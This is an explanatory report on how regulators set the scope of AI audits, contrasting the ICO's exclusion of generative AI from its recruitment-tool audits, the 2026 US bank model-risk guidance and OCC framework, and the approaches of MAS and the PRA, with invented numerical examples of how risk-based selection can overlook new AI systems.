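# How regulators set the scope of AI audits, and which capabilities go unexamined

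## What an audit's scope is and who sets it

A regulatory audit is a check, by a public authority or on its behalf, of whether an organisation meets a set of requirements. These requirements, called the audit criteria, can come from a statute, a technical standard or sometimes the organisation's own policy. *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines the audit scope as the "extent and boundaries" of the audit. The scope normally covers the places, units, activities and period that the auditors examine. Anything outside it is an exclusion, even if it is not written down.

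Exclusions from AI audits matter because readers can easily assume that a clean result covers more than the audit examined. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection authority, left out tools that use generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) when it audited makers of AI recruitment tools, as its *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) states.

### Audits and their neighbours

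In the UK, a data protection audit can be voluntary or compulsory. Section 129 of the *Data Protection Act 2018* lets the regulator assess, with a company's consent, whether the company follows good practice with personal data. The regulator must then tell the company the results. Section 146 provides for an "assessment notice", which obliges a company to let officials onto its premises, show them documents and equipment, and allow them to watch it process personal data. The company may appeal but may not decline, though officials can interview only employees who are willing. Since February 2026 the regulator can also use a notice to require the company to commission and pay for a report by an approved outsider, and since 30 September 2026 the power to issue notices has belonged to a new Information Commission. Both kinds of audit end in a report, and a compulsory one can lead to enforcement.

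A supervisory examination is part of an ongoing relationship between a regulator and a firm, most familiar from banking, and can begin without any suspicion. US law generally requires a full-scope, on-site examination of every insured bank at least once every 12 months, according to Justia's *2021 US Code* (2021). The bank cannot refuse, and examiners may take testimony under oath. Examiners also look at more than auditors do, judging a bank's condition, management and prospects as well as its compliance, according to the Federal Reserve's *Risk-focused Safety and Soundness Examinations and Inspections* (1996), a letter to its supervisors last revised in October 2025. They rate the bank and, if they find faults, demand corrections.

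In a sweep, several authorities, or several teams from one authority, check many organisations on one subject at the same time, but in less depth. In November 2025, 27 privacy authorities looked at 876 websites and apps that children use. In their report for the Global Privacy Enforcement Network (GPEN, 2026), the coordinators stressed that the sweep was "not in itself an investigation" and was not meant to establish breaches of law. A company has little to refuse when officials are looking at its public website. Sweeps under EU consumer law have more force. *Regulation (EU) 2017/2394* (2017) defines them as concerted investigations, and the authorities that run them can compel documents, inspect premises and make test purchases under a false identity. A sweep usually produces an overview of a market and a list of companies that deserve a closer look.

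In a sandbox, a company applies to develop or test a product under a regulator's supervision, and it can stay away if it dislikes the terms. It receives advice and a record of the trial, but rarely a verdict. Pre-release tests of AI models also depend largely on cooperation between the developer and an outside tester, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, two government bodies that test the most capable models. The developer is formally free to refuse. The tests produce findings about the model, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers have fixed safety problems that these two bodies found before release.

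An authority opens an incident investigation when something has gone wrong, or when it suspects that something has, and the company must answer. In UK data protection, the outcome may be a warning, a reprimand, an order to change practice or a fine, as the law firm RPC explains in *ICO consults on revised data protection enforcement procedural guidance*. Because the incident determines the scope, the investigation examines that issue closely but covers little of the rest of the company's systems.

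The AI literature uses terms such as "audit" more loosely than the law does. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of published work on auditing AI components as they work together, found that more than half of the documents didn't specify a role for an auditor, and that over 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals. Criteria varied so much that the reviewers judged the work closer to evaluation (measuring how a system behaves) than to audit in the established sense.

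### The decisions that fix scope

An AI system comes before an auditor only after a series of decisions, which different people make at different times.

Legislators first set the legal remit, which determines the organisations and activities a regulator has power to examine. A UK data protection auditor, for example, can examine whether a company complies with data protection law, but not a system that handles no personal data, however dangerous it may be. Within the remit, the regulator can exclude particular technologies or uses, as the ICO did with generative AI. Size thresholds remove or reduce scrutiny of smaller organisations. At the Federal Reserve, *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) directs staff to devote relatively more resources to large, complex banks and relatively fewer to small, simple ones.

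Regulators must also choose which organisations to audit. For its audits of police forces in 2021–22, the ICO weighed cases that others had referred to it, its own intelligence and known problems in the sector. The ICO's compulsory audits usually start from its complaints or investigations teams, according to the *Assessment Notice Audit Process Manual*, an undated internal guide. Using complaints is sensible because they are evidence, but a new product has had little time to attract any. By contrast, the Federal Reserve's letter to bank supervisors lists activities that are new to a bank among those that may carry high risk and deserve evaluation.

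Audit criteria determine what can count as a finding. In the UK, voluntary audits assess a company against good practice, while compulsory audits assess it against the law, so the same conduct might be criticised in a voluntary audit but not in a compulsory one. Auditors can observe a capability in use and still have nothing to report if no rule or standard covers it.

An audit's scope also includes the version of the system and the period covered. The ICO described the recruitment audits as a "snapshot in time", and most full-scope Federal Reserve examinations take place on or around a single date. That works reasonably well for a bank's loan book. But an AI developer may change the model, its surrounding software or the tools it can use without changing the product's name, which makes it unclear which system the report covers.

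Finally, an audit can fail if the auditor lacks access to the necessary records. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) covers systems that pursue a task over many steps and act through tools with little supervision. It argues that a claim about an agent is auditable only if the policy, the scope, the records and the rule for deciding are all fixed before the check, and the auditor can obtain the records. Those records are often poor. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) report that developers tend to treat documentation as slow and optional.

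Who sets the scope depends on the kind of audit. In the police audits, the ICO and each force agreed on the final scope. In a compulsory audit, the regulator sets the scope alone, but the company can appeal. The ICO manual warns staff that a company can refuse any request not covered by the notice and its terms of reference, and that demands beyond the evidenced risks could strengthen an appeal. A tribunal may revise the notice, and according to the manual, it is more likely to remove sections than add them. For private assessments of frontier models (those at or near the highest capability of their time), the scope is set in individual contracts that outsiders rarely see. Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of these assessments.

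### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a country uses 100 AI systems, 50 of an old type and 50 of a new type. At each of the seven decisions, 90% of the remaining old systems and 80% of the remaining new ones go through. All of these figures are invented for illustration.

| After this decision | Old systems left | New systems left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 |
| Legal remit | 45.0 | 40.0 |
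| Named exclusions | 40.5 | 32.0 |
| Size thresholds | 36.5 | 25.6 |
| Selection of companies | 32.8 | 20.5 |
| Audit criteria | 29.5 | 16.4 |
| Version and period | 26.6 | 13.1 |
| Access | 23.9 | 10.5 |

The auditors end up examining about 24 old systems and 10 new ones, so new systems make up half of the population but 30% of the sample. No official did anything drastic. At each of the seven steps, a new system was eight-ninths as likely to go through as an old one, which made it about 0.44 times as likely to get through all seven. If the gap were half as wide, with 90% of old systems and 85% of new ones going through each step, new systems would still be only 40% of the sample.

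If the regulator regards novelty as a risk and reverses the rates at the selection stage alone, new systems recover only to about 36%. To get equal numbers of new and old systems at the end by changing selection alone, it would have to select new systems at roughly twice the rate of old ones. A named exclusion that removes a whole technology has a pass rate of zero, so higher pass rates at later stages cannot offset it.

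The arithmetic is exact only if each rate is measured among the systems that passed the previous step. In practice, the obstacles overlap. A start-up's product may be new, small and badly documented, but if the size threshold has already removed it, it can't also fail on access. Measuring each rate separately across all 100 systems and then multiplying could therefore overstate the bias. The bias might also be reversed in some fields, if regulators focus on whatever is in the news.

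### Why regulators keep scope narrow

The most obvious reason to limit an audit's scope is staffing. When the ICO launched a new audit framework, it had issued 37 audit reports so far that year, 16 of them in criminal justice, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO launches audit framework to aid organisations' compliance*. At that rate, an office can examine a few subjects closely or many briefly. In a Federal Reserve statement (2025), Michelle Bowman, its Vice Chair for Supervision, defended concentrating on material financial risks as "sharpening" the focus, not narrowing it. That description is fair if the risks left out are in fact smaller, but examiners have to judge that before they have examined them.

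Regulators also limit an audit's scope so that they can compare results. The ICO reviewed the same areas at every recruitment company to identify common themes. The Maltese regulator explains in *2025 global privacy sweep examined websites and apps used by children* (IDPC, 2026) that the privacy authorities' 2025 sweep repeated one from 2015 to compare children's privacy then and now. Answers to a question added in 2025 could not be compared with answers from 2015. Not every limit on scope is meant to help comparison, though. Horizontal reviews examine one subject across several banks. Guynn and Williams also end these reviews in the groups that supervise the largest institutions, unless a senior official finds that the benefits of a particular review outweigh its costs.

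Companies also have a legitimate interest in knowing what an auditor may demand and what standard applies. A fixed scope meets that interest and protects the regulator's findings from challenge. For similar reasons, it makes sense to settle guidance before auditing a new technology, because an auditor who applies a rule that nobody has yet interpreted is partly writing the rule during the audit. This justifies only a temporary delay, since regulators learn what guidance should contain partly by examining real systems. If they won't issue guidance without evidence from audits, and won't audit without guidance, they will do neither.

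Technology changes faster than the rules and institutions that govern it, which writers on technology law call the pacing problem. The problem predates the current AI boom. In 1996 the Federal Reserve conceded that periodic checks based on testing transactions alone "cannot keep pace" with changes in banks' financial risks. It responded by putting more weight on how a bank manages risk, since a sound process should catch problems that arise between visits, and by spreading the examination of many large institutions over a year of targeted reviews. Thirty years later, Guynn and Williams tell examiners not to give excessive attention to processes and documentation that pose no material risk. Their memo concerns banks in general, not AI, and the qualification about material risk is important. Still, the 1996 approach was useful for fast-changing systems whose losses have not yet appeared in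 the accounts.

Brundage and colleagues say that an audit's conclusions about frontier AI can, in some respects, go out of date within days or weeks. They want auditors to be free to adjust scope as issues emerge. That freedom is in tension with a company's right to know what it must hand over, and with *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, which calls for scope to be fixed before the check. A regulator could reconcile these demands by fixing the scope of each check and checking more often, but that would need more staff, which brings back the first reason for narrow scope.

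### "Excluded from this audit" and "examined by nobody"

The arguments for narrow scope justify leaving a system out of a particular audit, but none requires that it never be examined. Organisations that audit themselves plan on this basis. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes an audit plan that sets out which units the auditors will cover in a given period, and a unit left out this year may be due next year. Brundage and colleagues accept that a single audit may concentrate on one domain, provided that all the auditors together cover the whole. The Federal Reserve must by law rely as far as possible on other supervisors' examinations of many of the banks owned by the holding companies it supervises.

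So when an audit excludes something, the next question is who else examined it. In the invented example, the auditors left about 40 new systems unexamined. If a bank supervisor had examined ten of them and an AI safety institute another five, the real gap would be the 25 or so that nobody had examined. In practice this number is much harder to establish, because bank supervisors report the results of their horizontal reviews to the banks in confidence, and contracts between developers and private assessors are seldom public. An outsider can usually show only that nobody has published an examination.

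Even a published examination may not cover the issue that matters to a person affected by the model. If a safety institute tests whether a model helps with cyberattacks, a rejected job applicant can't learn from the results whether a recruitment tool built on that model was fair.

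## Excluding a technology by name

A regulator that excludes a technology by name also excludes every product built on it, whether the product drafts job adverts or rejects applicants. Officials can do this in one sentence, and if they publish it, outsiders can later check who examined the technology instead. Two cases allow that check. The ICO left generative AI and biometric analysis out of its audits of recruitment tools, and the US federal bank regulators left generative AI and AI agents out of their guidance on model risk, the risk that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions by relying on a quantitative model.

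### The ICO's audits of recruitment tools

The ICO audited developers and suppliers of AI recruitment tools, with their consent, from August 2023 to May 2024. Some of the tools search databases for people who fit a vacancy. Others score CVs, predict which candidates will do well in the selection process, or mark games, psychometric tests and interviews.

The auditors covered the same ten areas at each company. Six would apply to almost any business that handles personal data: privacy management, limits on what the company collects and why, relations with third parties, security, openness towards candidates, and risk assessment. The other four were specific to AI: trade-offs between privacy and other aims, the use of personal data to train and test the tool, accuracy and bias, and human review. The auditors interviewed privacy and technical staff and read policies, design documents, system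 specifications and management information. The ICO's list of the key elements of its method doesn't include running the tools on test candidates, so its findings on bias probably rest largely on the companies' own tests.

Even so, the auditors found serious problems. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Several companies guessed candidates' gender and ethnicity, often from their names, to check for bias. The guesses worked only for broad categories and were too unreliable for this purpose. Companies also often made them without a lawful basis or the candidate's knowledge. Some suppliers had scraped profiles from job sites and social media to build databases covering millions of people. One company said it kept profiles for a year, but it restarted that period whenever it updated a profile, so it kept most of its database indefinitely. Recruiters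 and candidates rarely knew about this reuse of data, so complaints would probably not have exposed it.

One supplier had launched its tool without a planned accuracy test, reasoning that it was "at least better than random". The ICO noted that this tool gave only indicative grades in very limited areas, and that trained managers made the decisions. It added that the same standard would usually not meet legal requirements if the AI made recruitment decisions without human intervention.

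In all, the auditors made 296 recommendations and 42 advisory notes. The companies accepted 97% of the recommendations in full and the rest in part. The ICO then followed up with the companies that had significant outstanding risks and confirmed that they had worked towards implementing the recommendations. This doesn't establish that they fixed the problems, but it's a good result for voluntary audits.

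### Where the ICO drew the line

The ICO explained both exclusions by pointing to other work. It left out AI that processes biometric data, such as emotion detection in video interviews, because it had reviewed biometric data and neurotechnology and was producing separate guidance. It also left out generative AI, "such as for chatbots and drafting job adverts". It acknowledged that recruiters were increasingly using generative AI, but said it was exploring the privacy risks elsewhere. It did not claim that either technology was less risky than the tools it audited.

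Some products were only partly in scope. The audits covered tools that assess a candidate's language, tone and content in a video interview to predict a personality type, but not tools that process biometric data to detect emotion in the same interview. They also covered natural language processing, the broad field of software that handles human language, but not generative models, which belong to that field. A supplier that replaced an older text classifier with a generative model could therefore have moved its product out of scope without changing anything a recruiter or candidate would notice.

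A better argument for the exclusion, which the ICO didn't make, is that the suppliers' usual tests are hard to apply to programs that write text. Many of the suppliers tested for bias with the "four-fifths rule", under which each group's selection rate must be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. If a tool passes 50% of men and 38% of women, the ratio is 0.76 and the tool fails. The rule can't be applied to a program that drafts job adverts, because the program doesn't select anyone. Its wording may still put some people off applying, but an auditor would need another method to detect that. The suppliers' usual measures of accuracy compare a tool's output with an expected result, which is difficult for a chatbot because its answer may have no single correct version.

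This argument covers only part of the audit, however. Without a new test of bias, an auditor can check how long a chatbot's supplier keeps candidates' messages, whether it reuses them for training and what it tells candidates. The ICO could have examined generative tools in the six general areas and postponed the rest. Its results would have been somewhat less comparable between companies, but it would have had evidence about a technology it knew was increasingly used.

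### What the ICO did about the excluded technologies

Between January and September 2024, the ICO consulted in five rounds on how data protection law applies to generative AI. The rounds covered the legal basis for scraping training data from the web, the reuse of data for new purposes, accuracy, people's rights over their data, and the division of legal responsibility between developers and the companies that use their models. The ICO published its conclusions in December 2024, a month after the recruitment report. For part of this time it was auditing older tools while asking how the law applied to newer ones, as one would expect from an office that wants guidance before audits. But the consultations concerned generative AI in general, and although they clarified what a supplier of a recruitment chatbot should do, they produced no evidence about what any supplier was doing.

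The follow-up on emotion detection was less direct. The ICO had already warned organisations in October 2022 about emotion analysis, which it considered immature and liable to discriminate, so it can't have left the technology out of the audits for lack of concern. In February 2024, while the audits were still running, it published guidance on biometric recognition. The guidance covers systems that identify people or verify who they are. Software that infers a candidate's mood from a face may do neither, so its supplier would have found only some of the advice it needed there.

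In June 2025 the ICO made automated decisions in recruitment a priority in its AI and biometrics strategy. According to SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* (2026), it promised to scrutinise major employers and recruitment platforms, publish its findings and hold employers to account. The resulting report draws on voluntary conversations with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO concluded that many employers who automate recruitment are probably making decisions without meaningful human involvement, and that the law therefore requires more safeguards than they seem to have. It asked employers to monitor for bias, tell candidates about automated decisions and explain how to challenge them. It also put updated guidance out for consultation until 29 May 2026.

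In 2023–24 the auditors could examine whether a supplier intended managers to make the decisions, but they weren't auditing the employers, whose managers may not have made them. The supplier whose tool was "better than random" was acceptable only because people made the decisions. The 2026 report suggests that auditors should be slow to rely on human reviewers they haven't seen at work, though it doesn't show that this supplier's customers misused the tool.

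SCL doesn't mention generative AI in its account of the conversations with employers. The ICO defined their subject by what a system does, and the legal test for a solely automated decision depends on the human involvement and the effect on the person. A generative model that ranks or rejects candidates without meaningful review would meet that test, but a tool that only drafts adverts would not, and a chatbot would meet it only if it screened people out. The ICO's later work could therefore cover the more consequential generative tools, but not all the uses it had named when it excluded the technology.

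None of these exercises was an audit like those the recruitment suppliers went through in 2023–24. The ICO has also looked at developers of foundation models and asked for evidence on AI agents, but that work starts from the underlying technology rather than recruitment. The lack of such an audit has practical consequences for job applicants. An auditor with access to a supplier's design documents can discover that a tool guesses ethnicity from names, but an official who talks to an employer may not, because the employer may not know.

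### What the 2011 US guidance asked of banks

US banks have long used models to decide who gets a loan, detect fraud and estimate losses. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on managing the risks of these models. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, adopted it in June 2017.

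The 2011 guidance defined a model as a quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The agencies expected a bank to test a model while developing it and to have people independent of the developers validate it. Validation meant checking that the design made sense, monitoring the model in use, and comparing its predictions with what later happened. The agencies also expected banks to keep an inventory of their models and review each one at least once a year. The central idea was "effective challenge", or criticism from people who understand the model and have enough independence and standing to get it changed.

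It is harder to establish how far banks applied this to generative AI. In May 2025 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported that financial regulators oversaw AI in general mainly through existing laws, guidance and examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). But the definition of a "model" fitted generative AI awkwardly. Although a language model works by statistical calculation, the memo or email it writes isn't a quantitative estimate. A language model used to score loan applications would have counted as a "model" on almost any reading, but a bank could have argued that one used to summarise meetings didn't. Large banks put some generative tools through their model risk teams, but they don't publish their inventories, so an outsider can't count the tools or tell how thoroughly those teams tested them.

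### The exclusion of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into numerical estimates. The agencies added the word "complex" and dropped mathematical theories from the list. They also excluded simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules without statistical, economic or financial theory behind it.

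A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI but leaves other kinds of AI in scope. The agencies' only explanation is that generative and agentic models are "novel and rapidly evolving" and "as such" outside the scope. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change to national banks, repeats the footnote's sentence and also withdraws the OCC's handbook on model risk and its older guidance on credit-scoring models. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) applies the new text to all institutions the FDIC supervises.

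The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets, reasoning that smaller banks usually have internal practices suited to their size. But they say it may also be relevant to a smaller bank that has many models, or complex ones, or that does business outside traditional community banking. The exclusion of generative AI has no such exception, so a generative model that decides on mortgages at a bank with $500 billion in assets is outside the guidance, however much money is at stake.

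Four invented systems show how far the guidance departs from the consequences of failure.

| Invented system | Within the April 2026 guidance? | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Complex statistical model that decides small loans | Yes | Wrongful refusals and bad debts |
| Generative model that decides the same loans | No | Wrongful refusals and bad debts |
| Fixed-rule program that can send payments | No | Money goes to the wrong account |
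| Generative tool that drafts internal memos | No | Little harm if staff check the drafts |

If a bank replaced the first system with the second, the guidance would no longer apply, even though the applicants and the loans would be the same. The exclusion is less arbitrary in the last row, where full validation would cost more than it was worth. But the bank could have avoided full validation under the guidance too, since the agencies let banks do much less for models they judge immaterial.

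### Duties that still bind banks

Excluding generative AI had a limited effect, because the guidance is weak even for the models it covers. The agencies say that it contains no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. The guidance therefore gives banks little more than a description of good practice for traditional credit models, which they lack for generative AI.

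Supervisors may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. Under the footnote that excludes generative AI, banks' own risk management and governance should determine the controls for any tool the guidance doesn't cover. Other laws apply whether or not the guidance covers the technology. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for example, a lender that refuses credit must be able to give the applicant the main reasons, even if a generative model made the decision.

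Commentators disagreed about what the agencies had meant. The American Banker opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* rejects the common view that regulators were stepping back, and attributes the exclusion to the technology changing too fast for a fixed framework. Another, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, objects that bankers now have to sort out many concerns by themselves, especially about agents. Both can be right, because a regulator may have a good reason for not writing rules and still leave banks to guess what a future examiner will think of their choices.

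In April the agencies said they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management, and in particular on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. The announcement did not include the questions they would ask. On 9 July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still called the request "planned". It is unclear whether the agencies have issued it since.

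### Examiners asked about the excluded technology anyway

Examiners still asked about generative AI even though the guidance left it out. According to a Reuters report based on unnamed sources and summarised by PYMNTS, OCC and Federal Reserve examiners were asking banks detailed questions about AI during routine examinations by June 2026. They asked whether a system could reach or infer data beyond its authorised limits, whether the bank could shut it down, and whether suppliers and their subcontractors met the bank's standards. The sources said the questions were meant only to improve the regulators' understanding.

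By October the questions had become more pointed. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, report that three leading US regulators were asking banks about their use of advanced models, including whether they used Chinese-developed technology, whether they used agents in cyber defence, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. These accounts also come from unnamed people, but they agree with each other and with the formal step the OCC took a few weeks later.

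State regulators supervise about 79% of US banks. Meanwhile, in September, their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use when they inspect a bank's AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). A week later, state attorneys general warned Congress about AI's dangers to the financial system. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) contrasts their demands with the federal agencies' decision to exclude AI agents from their guidance.

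On 4 November 2026, six and a half months after the exclusion, the OCC, one of the three agencies, issued a framework for its own examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following an executive order, the OCC now uses "super intelligence" for the technologies it used to call artificial intelligence. It notes that the April guidance already covers other kinds of AI, and that the framework is therefore "more applicable" to generative and agentic systems. The framework is thus largely about the technologies that the April guidance excluded.

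The OCC (2026) again describes these technologies as novel and undergoing rapid evolution, in almost the same words as in April, but draws the opposite conclusion. Because the technology is changing, it calls the framework a "living document" and intends to update it regularly. Examiners get sixteen components to consider, from a system's permitted uses to testing and internal audit. The OCC suggests classifying a system by the consequences of failure, the authority the bank has given it and the degree of human oversight, rather than by its technical sophistication. By that test, the April guidance sorted systems on the wrong property. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-following agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafting.

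The framework also brings back some ideas that the footnote had set aside. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC considers some principles of model risk management instructive for generative AI. It would adapt them to systems whose output varies between runs or that suppliers keep updating. Before deploying a system, a bank may also record what the system is allowed to do, who may start it, which data it may access and when a person must step in.

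The framework creates no new duties, however. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that banks do not have to assess themselves against it. The framework also contains no enforceable standards. Because it is only the OCC's, it does not cover state-chartered banks supervised by the Federal Reserve or the FDIC. The OCC has put generative AI back into the scope of examination but set almost no audit criteria. Examiners know what to ask, but to require a change they must still show that the bank has broken a law or behaved unsafely.

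Some politicians think this threshold is the larger problem. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, and warned that these policies could obstruct oversight of risks that AI makes worse. If these politicians are right, including generative AI in the April guidance would have achieved little, because the agencies had already promised not to criticise anyone for departing from it.

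### Regulators that kept the technology in

In mid-2024, Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), reviewed how selected banks were managing the risks of AI models, including generative ones. It published its observations that December. In November 2025 it proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions, with consultation open until the end of January 2026. The proposal explicitly covers generative AI and AI agents. An institution would keep an inventory of its AI, assess each use by its possible impact, its complexity and the institution's reliance on it, and apply stronger controls where the risk is greater. MAS accommodates different institutions and technologies by making its expectations proportionate, so a small firm with a low-risk chatbot would have little to do.

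MAS had therefore looked at generative AI in banks before it proposed any rules for it. The ICO consulted on the law while leaving the technology out of its audits. The American agencies wrote the exclusion first and, according to Reuters' sources, were asking banks by June how they used AI. MAS had an easier task, with one regulator and a far smaller banking system. But size doesn't explain the order of the steps, because any of the larger agencies could review selected banks.

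The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, doesn't name generative AI in its principles on model risk, in force since May 2024, but its definition of a model can cover it. The definition is close to the American one of 2011, except that the American agencies require "quantitative estimates" and the PRA accepts output that is quantitative or qualitative. A language model that writes an assessment of a borrower can therefore count as a model under the PRA's definition. The PRA also asks firms to consider applying relevant parts of their controls to complex rule-based methods that materially affect decisions, even if those methods don't qualify as models.

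The PRA's principles have a large gap too, since they apply only to firms with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements. They exclude many smaller banks, whatever AI those banks use. The PRA also didn't write the principles with agents in mind. A definition based on output works well for a system that produces an assessment, but less well for one that carries out a series of transactions. Still, a bank has to look at what a new tool does to decide whether it is covered, so a supplier can't change the answer by renaming the technology.

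### Waiting for the technology to settle

The case for waiting is stronger than critics of the April guidance usually admit. Traditional validation assumes that a model stays the same long enough to be tested, but a supplier may update a generative model several times a year. If regulators demanded full validation after every update, banks would have to ignore the rule, keep using an old version with known faults, or give up the tool. Giving it up can also do harm, for instance if the tool catches fraud that staff miss. American Banker's article on regulatory silence describes the 2011 guidance as a defence against bad models, and credits its replacement with taking into account the risk of not using models.

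The best evidence for caution is probably that banks can come to treat guidance as mandatory. In 2025 the OCC felt it had to tell community banks that its guidance, which was 14 years old and had never been binding, did not require them to validate their models every year. If small banks could mistake flexible advice about familiar models for an annual obligation, they might do the same with early advice about agents, and keep following it long after the agents had changed.

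But the harm in that example came as much from the age of the text as from its timing. The agencies left their main guidance on model risk in place for 15 years. At that rate, a mistake about generative AI would stay in the guidance through many generations of models, whereas with yearly revisions it would last a year. The OCC's promise to keep its framework up to date is an attempt to correct such mistakes sooner. The framework is only a month old, so it's too early to say whether the OCC will keep the promise. Frequent revision would also burden banks, which would have to keep up with the changes.

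Waiting is also a problem because nobody has said when it should end. The April footnote contains no date and no test for when a technology stops being novel, and generative AI may keep changing quickly for as long as banks use it. Meanwhile, the exclusion applies during the years when banks are choosing suppliers, connecting agents to their payment systems and training staff, which is when a supervisor's advice would be easiest to follow.

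Most of the arguments for delay give a regulator reason to postpone detailed criteria, but little reason to postpone examining the technology. The ICO could have asked chatbot suppliers about data retention before deciding how to measure bias in free text. American examiners asked banks whether they could shut their systems down, and did not need to define "model" first.

Bankers can reply that any question from an examiner puts pressure on a bank. A bank that is asked the same question repeatedly will start preparing an answer, and it may build controls that no rule requires. The OCC seems aware of this, since it states that its framework sets no expectations for banks, but the confusion over annual validation suggests that such disclaimers may not work. Bowman, of the Federal Reserve, would limit the pressure by treating low-risk uses of AI more lightly, according to Campbell (2026), in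 *Bowman*. That limit is sensible, but examiners can apply it only if they know which uses are low-risk, and they can't learn that from the name of the technology.

On balance, the evidence supports a narrower exclusion than either the ICO or the American agencies adopted. A regulator can reasonably withhold a particular test or standard that doesn't yet fit a technology, as the four-fifths rule doesn't fit a program that drafts adverts. It has much less reason to exclude the whole technology, and even less to do so without setting a date to revisit the decision. In March 2021, the American agencies asked banks how they used AI and whether they needed clearer rules (ABA Banking Journal, *Agencies Seek Information on Banks’ Use of AI, Machine Learning*, 2021). Five years later, they excluded the newest kinds of AI and announced that they would ask again.

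## Choosing which companies to examine

Even regulators that exclude no technology by name can't visit every company, so many select by risk. They estimate how much harm each organisation could do and how likely that is, then inspect those with the highest scores. This method works much better for businesses with long records than for a company that started using AI agents six months ago, and it doesn't help with a supplier that the regulator has no power to visit.

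### How regulators rank companies by risk

*Really Responsive Risk-Based Regulation* (Black and Baldwin, 2010) describes the usual procedure. A regulator first decides which harms it exists to prevent and how much risk it will tolerate. It then scores each organisation for the likelihood and size of the harm it might cause, combines the scores to rank the organisations, and sends most of its inspectors to those near the top.

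The size of a potential harm is easier to score than its likelihood, because a regulator can usually find out how many customers a company has and what sort of data or money it handles. To score likelihood, regulators consider how dangerous the activity is and how well the company manages it. They judge management from records they already hold, such as complaints, past breaches and earlier inspection results. A company with many complaints on file will also find it hard to argue that the regulator singled it out unfairly.

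But a new use of AI has had little time to show up in such a file, and a company can't have a record of breaking a rule that nobody has yet applied to its technology.

A short record can hide a lot. In a hypothetical example, three companies have the same number of customers and would do the same damage each time something went wrong.

| Invented company | Years in the market | Complaints | Complaints per year | Highest yearly rate the record allows |
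|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender | 10 | 30 | 3 | 4.1 |
| Insurer | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Start-up with an AI agent | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The last column gives the 95% upper confidence limit on each company's yearly complaint rate. If complaints arrive independently at a steady rate of *r* a year, the probability of receiving none in *t* years is e^(−*rt*), which falls to 5% when *rt* is about 3. The limit for a company with no complaints is therefore about 3/*t*, which is 0.3 a year for the insurer and 6 a year for the start-up. Neither company has had a complaint, but the start-up's limit is twenty times as high because its record is much shorter.

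A regulator that ranks the companies by complaints per year visits the lender first and treats the other two as equally safe. Ranking them by the last column would put the start-up first. If only one in ten people harmed by the start-up's agent notices and complains, its complaint record is consistent with 60 harmful incidents a year.

But ranking by the upper limit alone would have inspectors spending their time on firms that may close before they have many customers. A company that had traded for a week without a complaint, for example, would have a limit of 156 a year. A more workable approach would be to treat a short record as missing information, and to look at a new company once it has enough customers for a mistake to matter.

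Black and Baldwin warn that risk-based regulators tend to concentrate on the risks they already know, and they want regulators to keep checking whether their scoring system still works. Without those checks, a company's low score can persist because the regulator never visits and so finds nothing that would raise it. *When Risk-Based Regulation Aims Low* (2012) covers the organisations ranked as lowest risk. Many small risks can add up to a large one, so a regulator needs an inexpensive way to check on organisations it rarely visits, such as an occasional random inspection.

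With AI, small risks can add up because many companies share a component. If 10,000 small firms use the same language model to answer their customers, each may score low for risk, but a fault in the model affects them all. Ranking those firms more carefully won't lead the regulator to examine the model, so it would have to add the model's developer to the list.

### The ICO's foundation model programme

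The ICO did this in 2025. Its 2024 consultation on generative AI had drawn more than 200 responses. Announcing the results in *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people*, Almond (2024) complained of a "serious lack of transparency" in the industry, especially about training data. Almond was the ICO's executive director of regulatory risk, so developers could expect closer attention.

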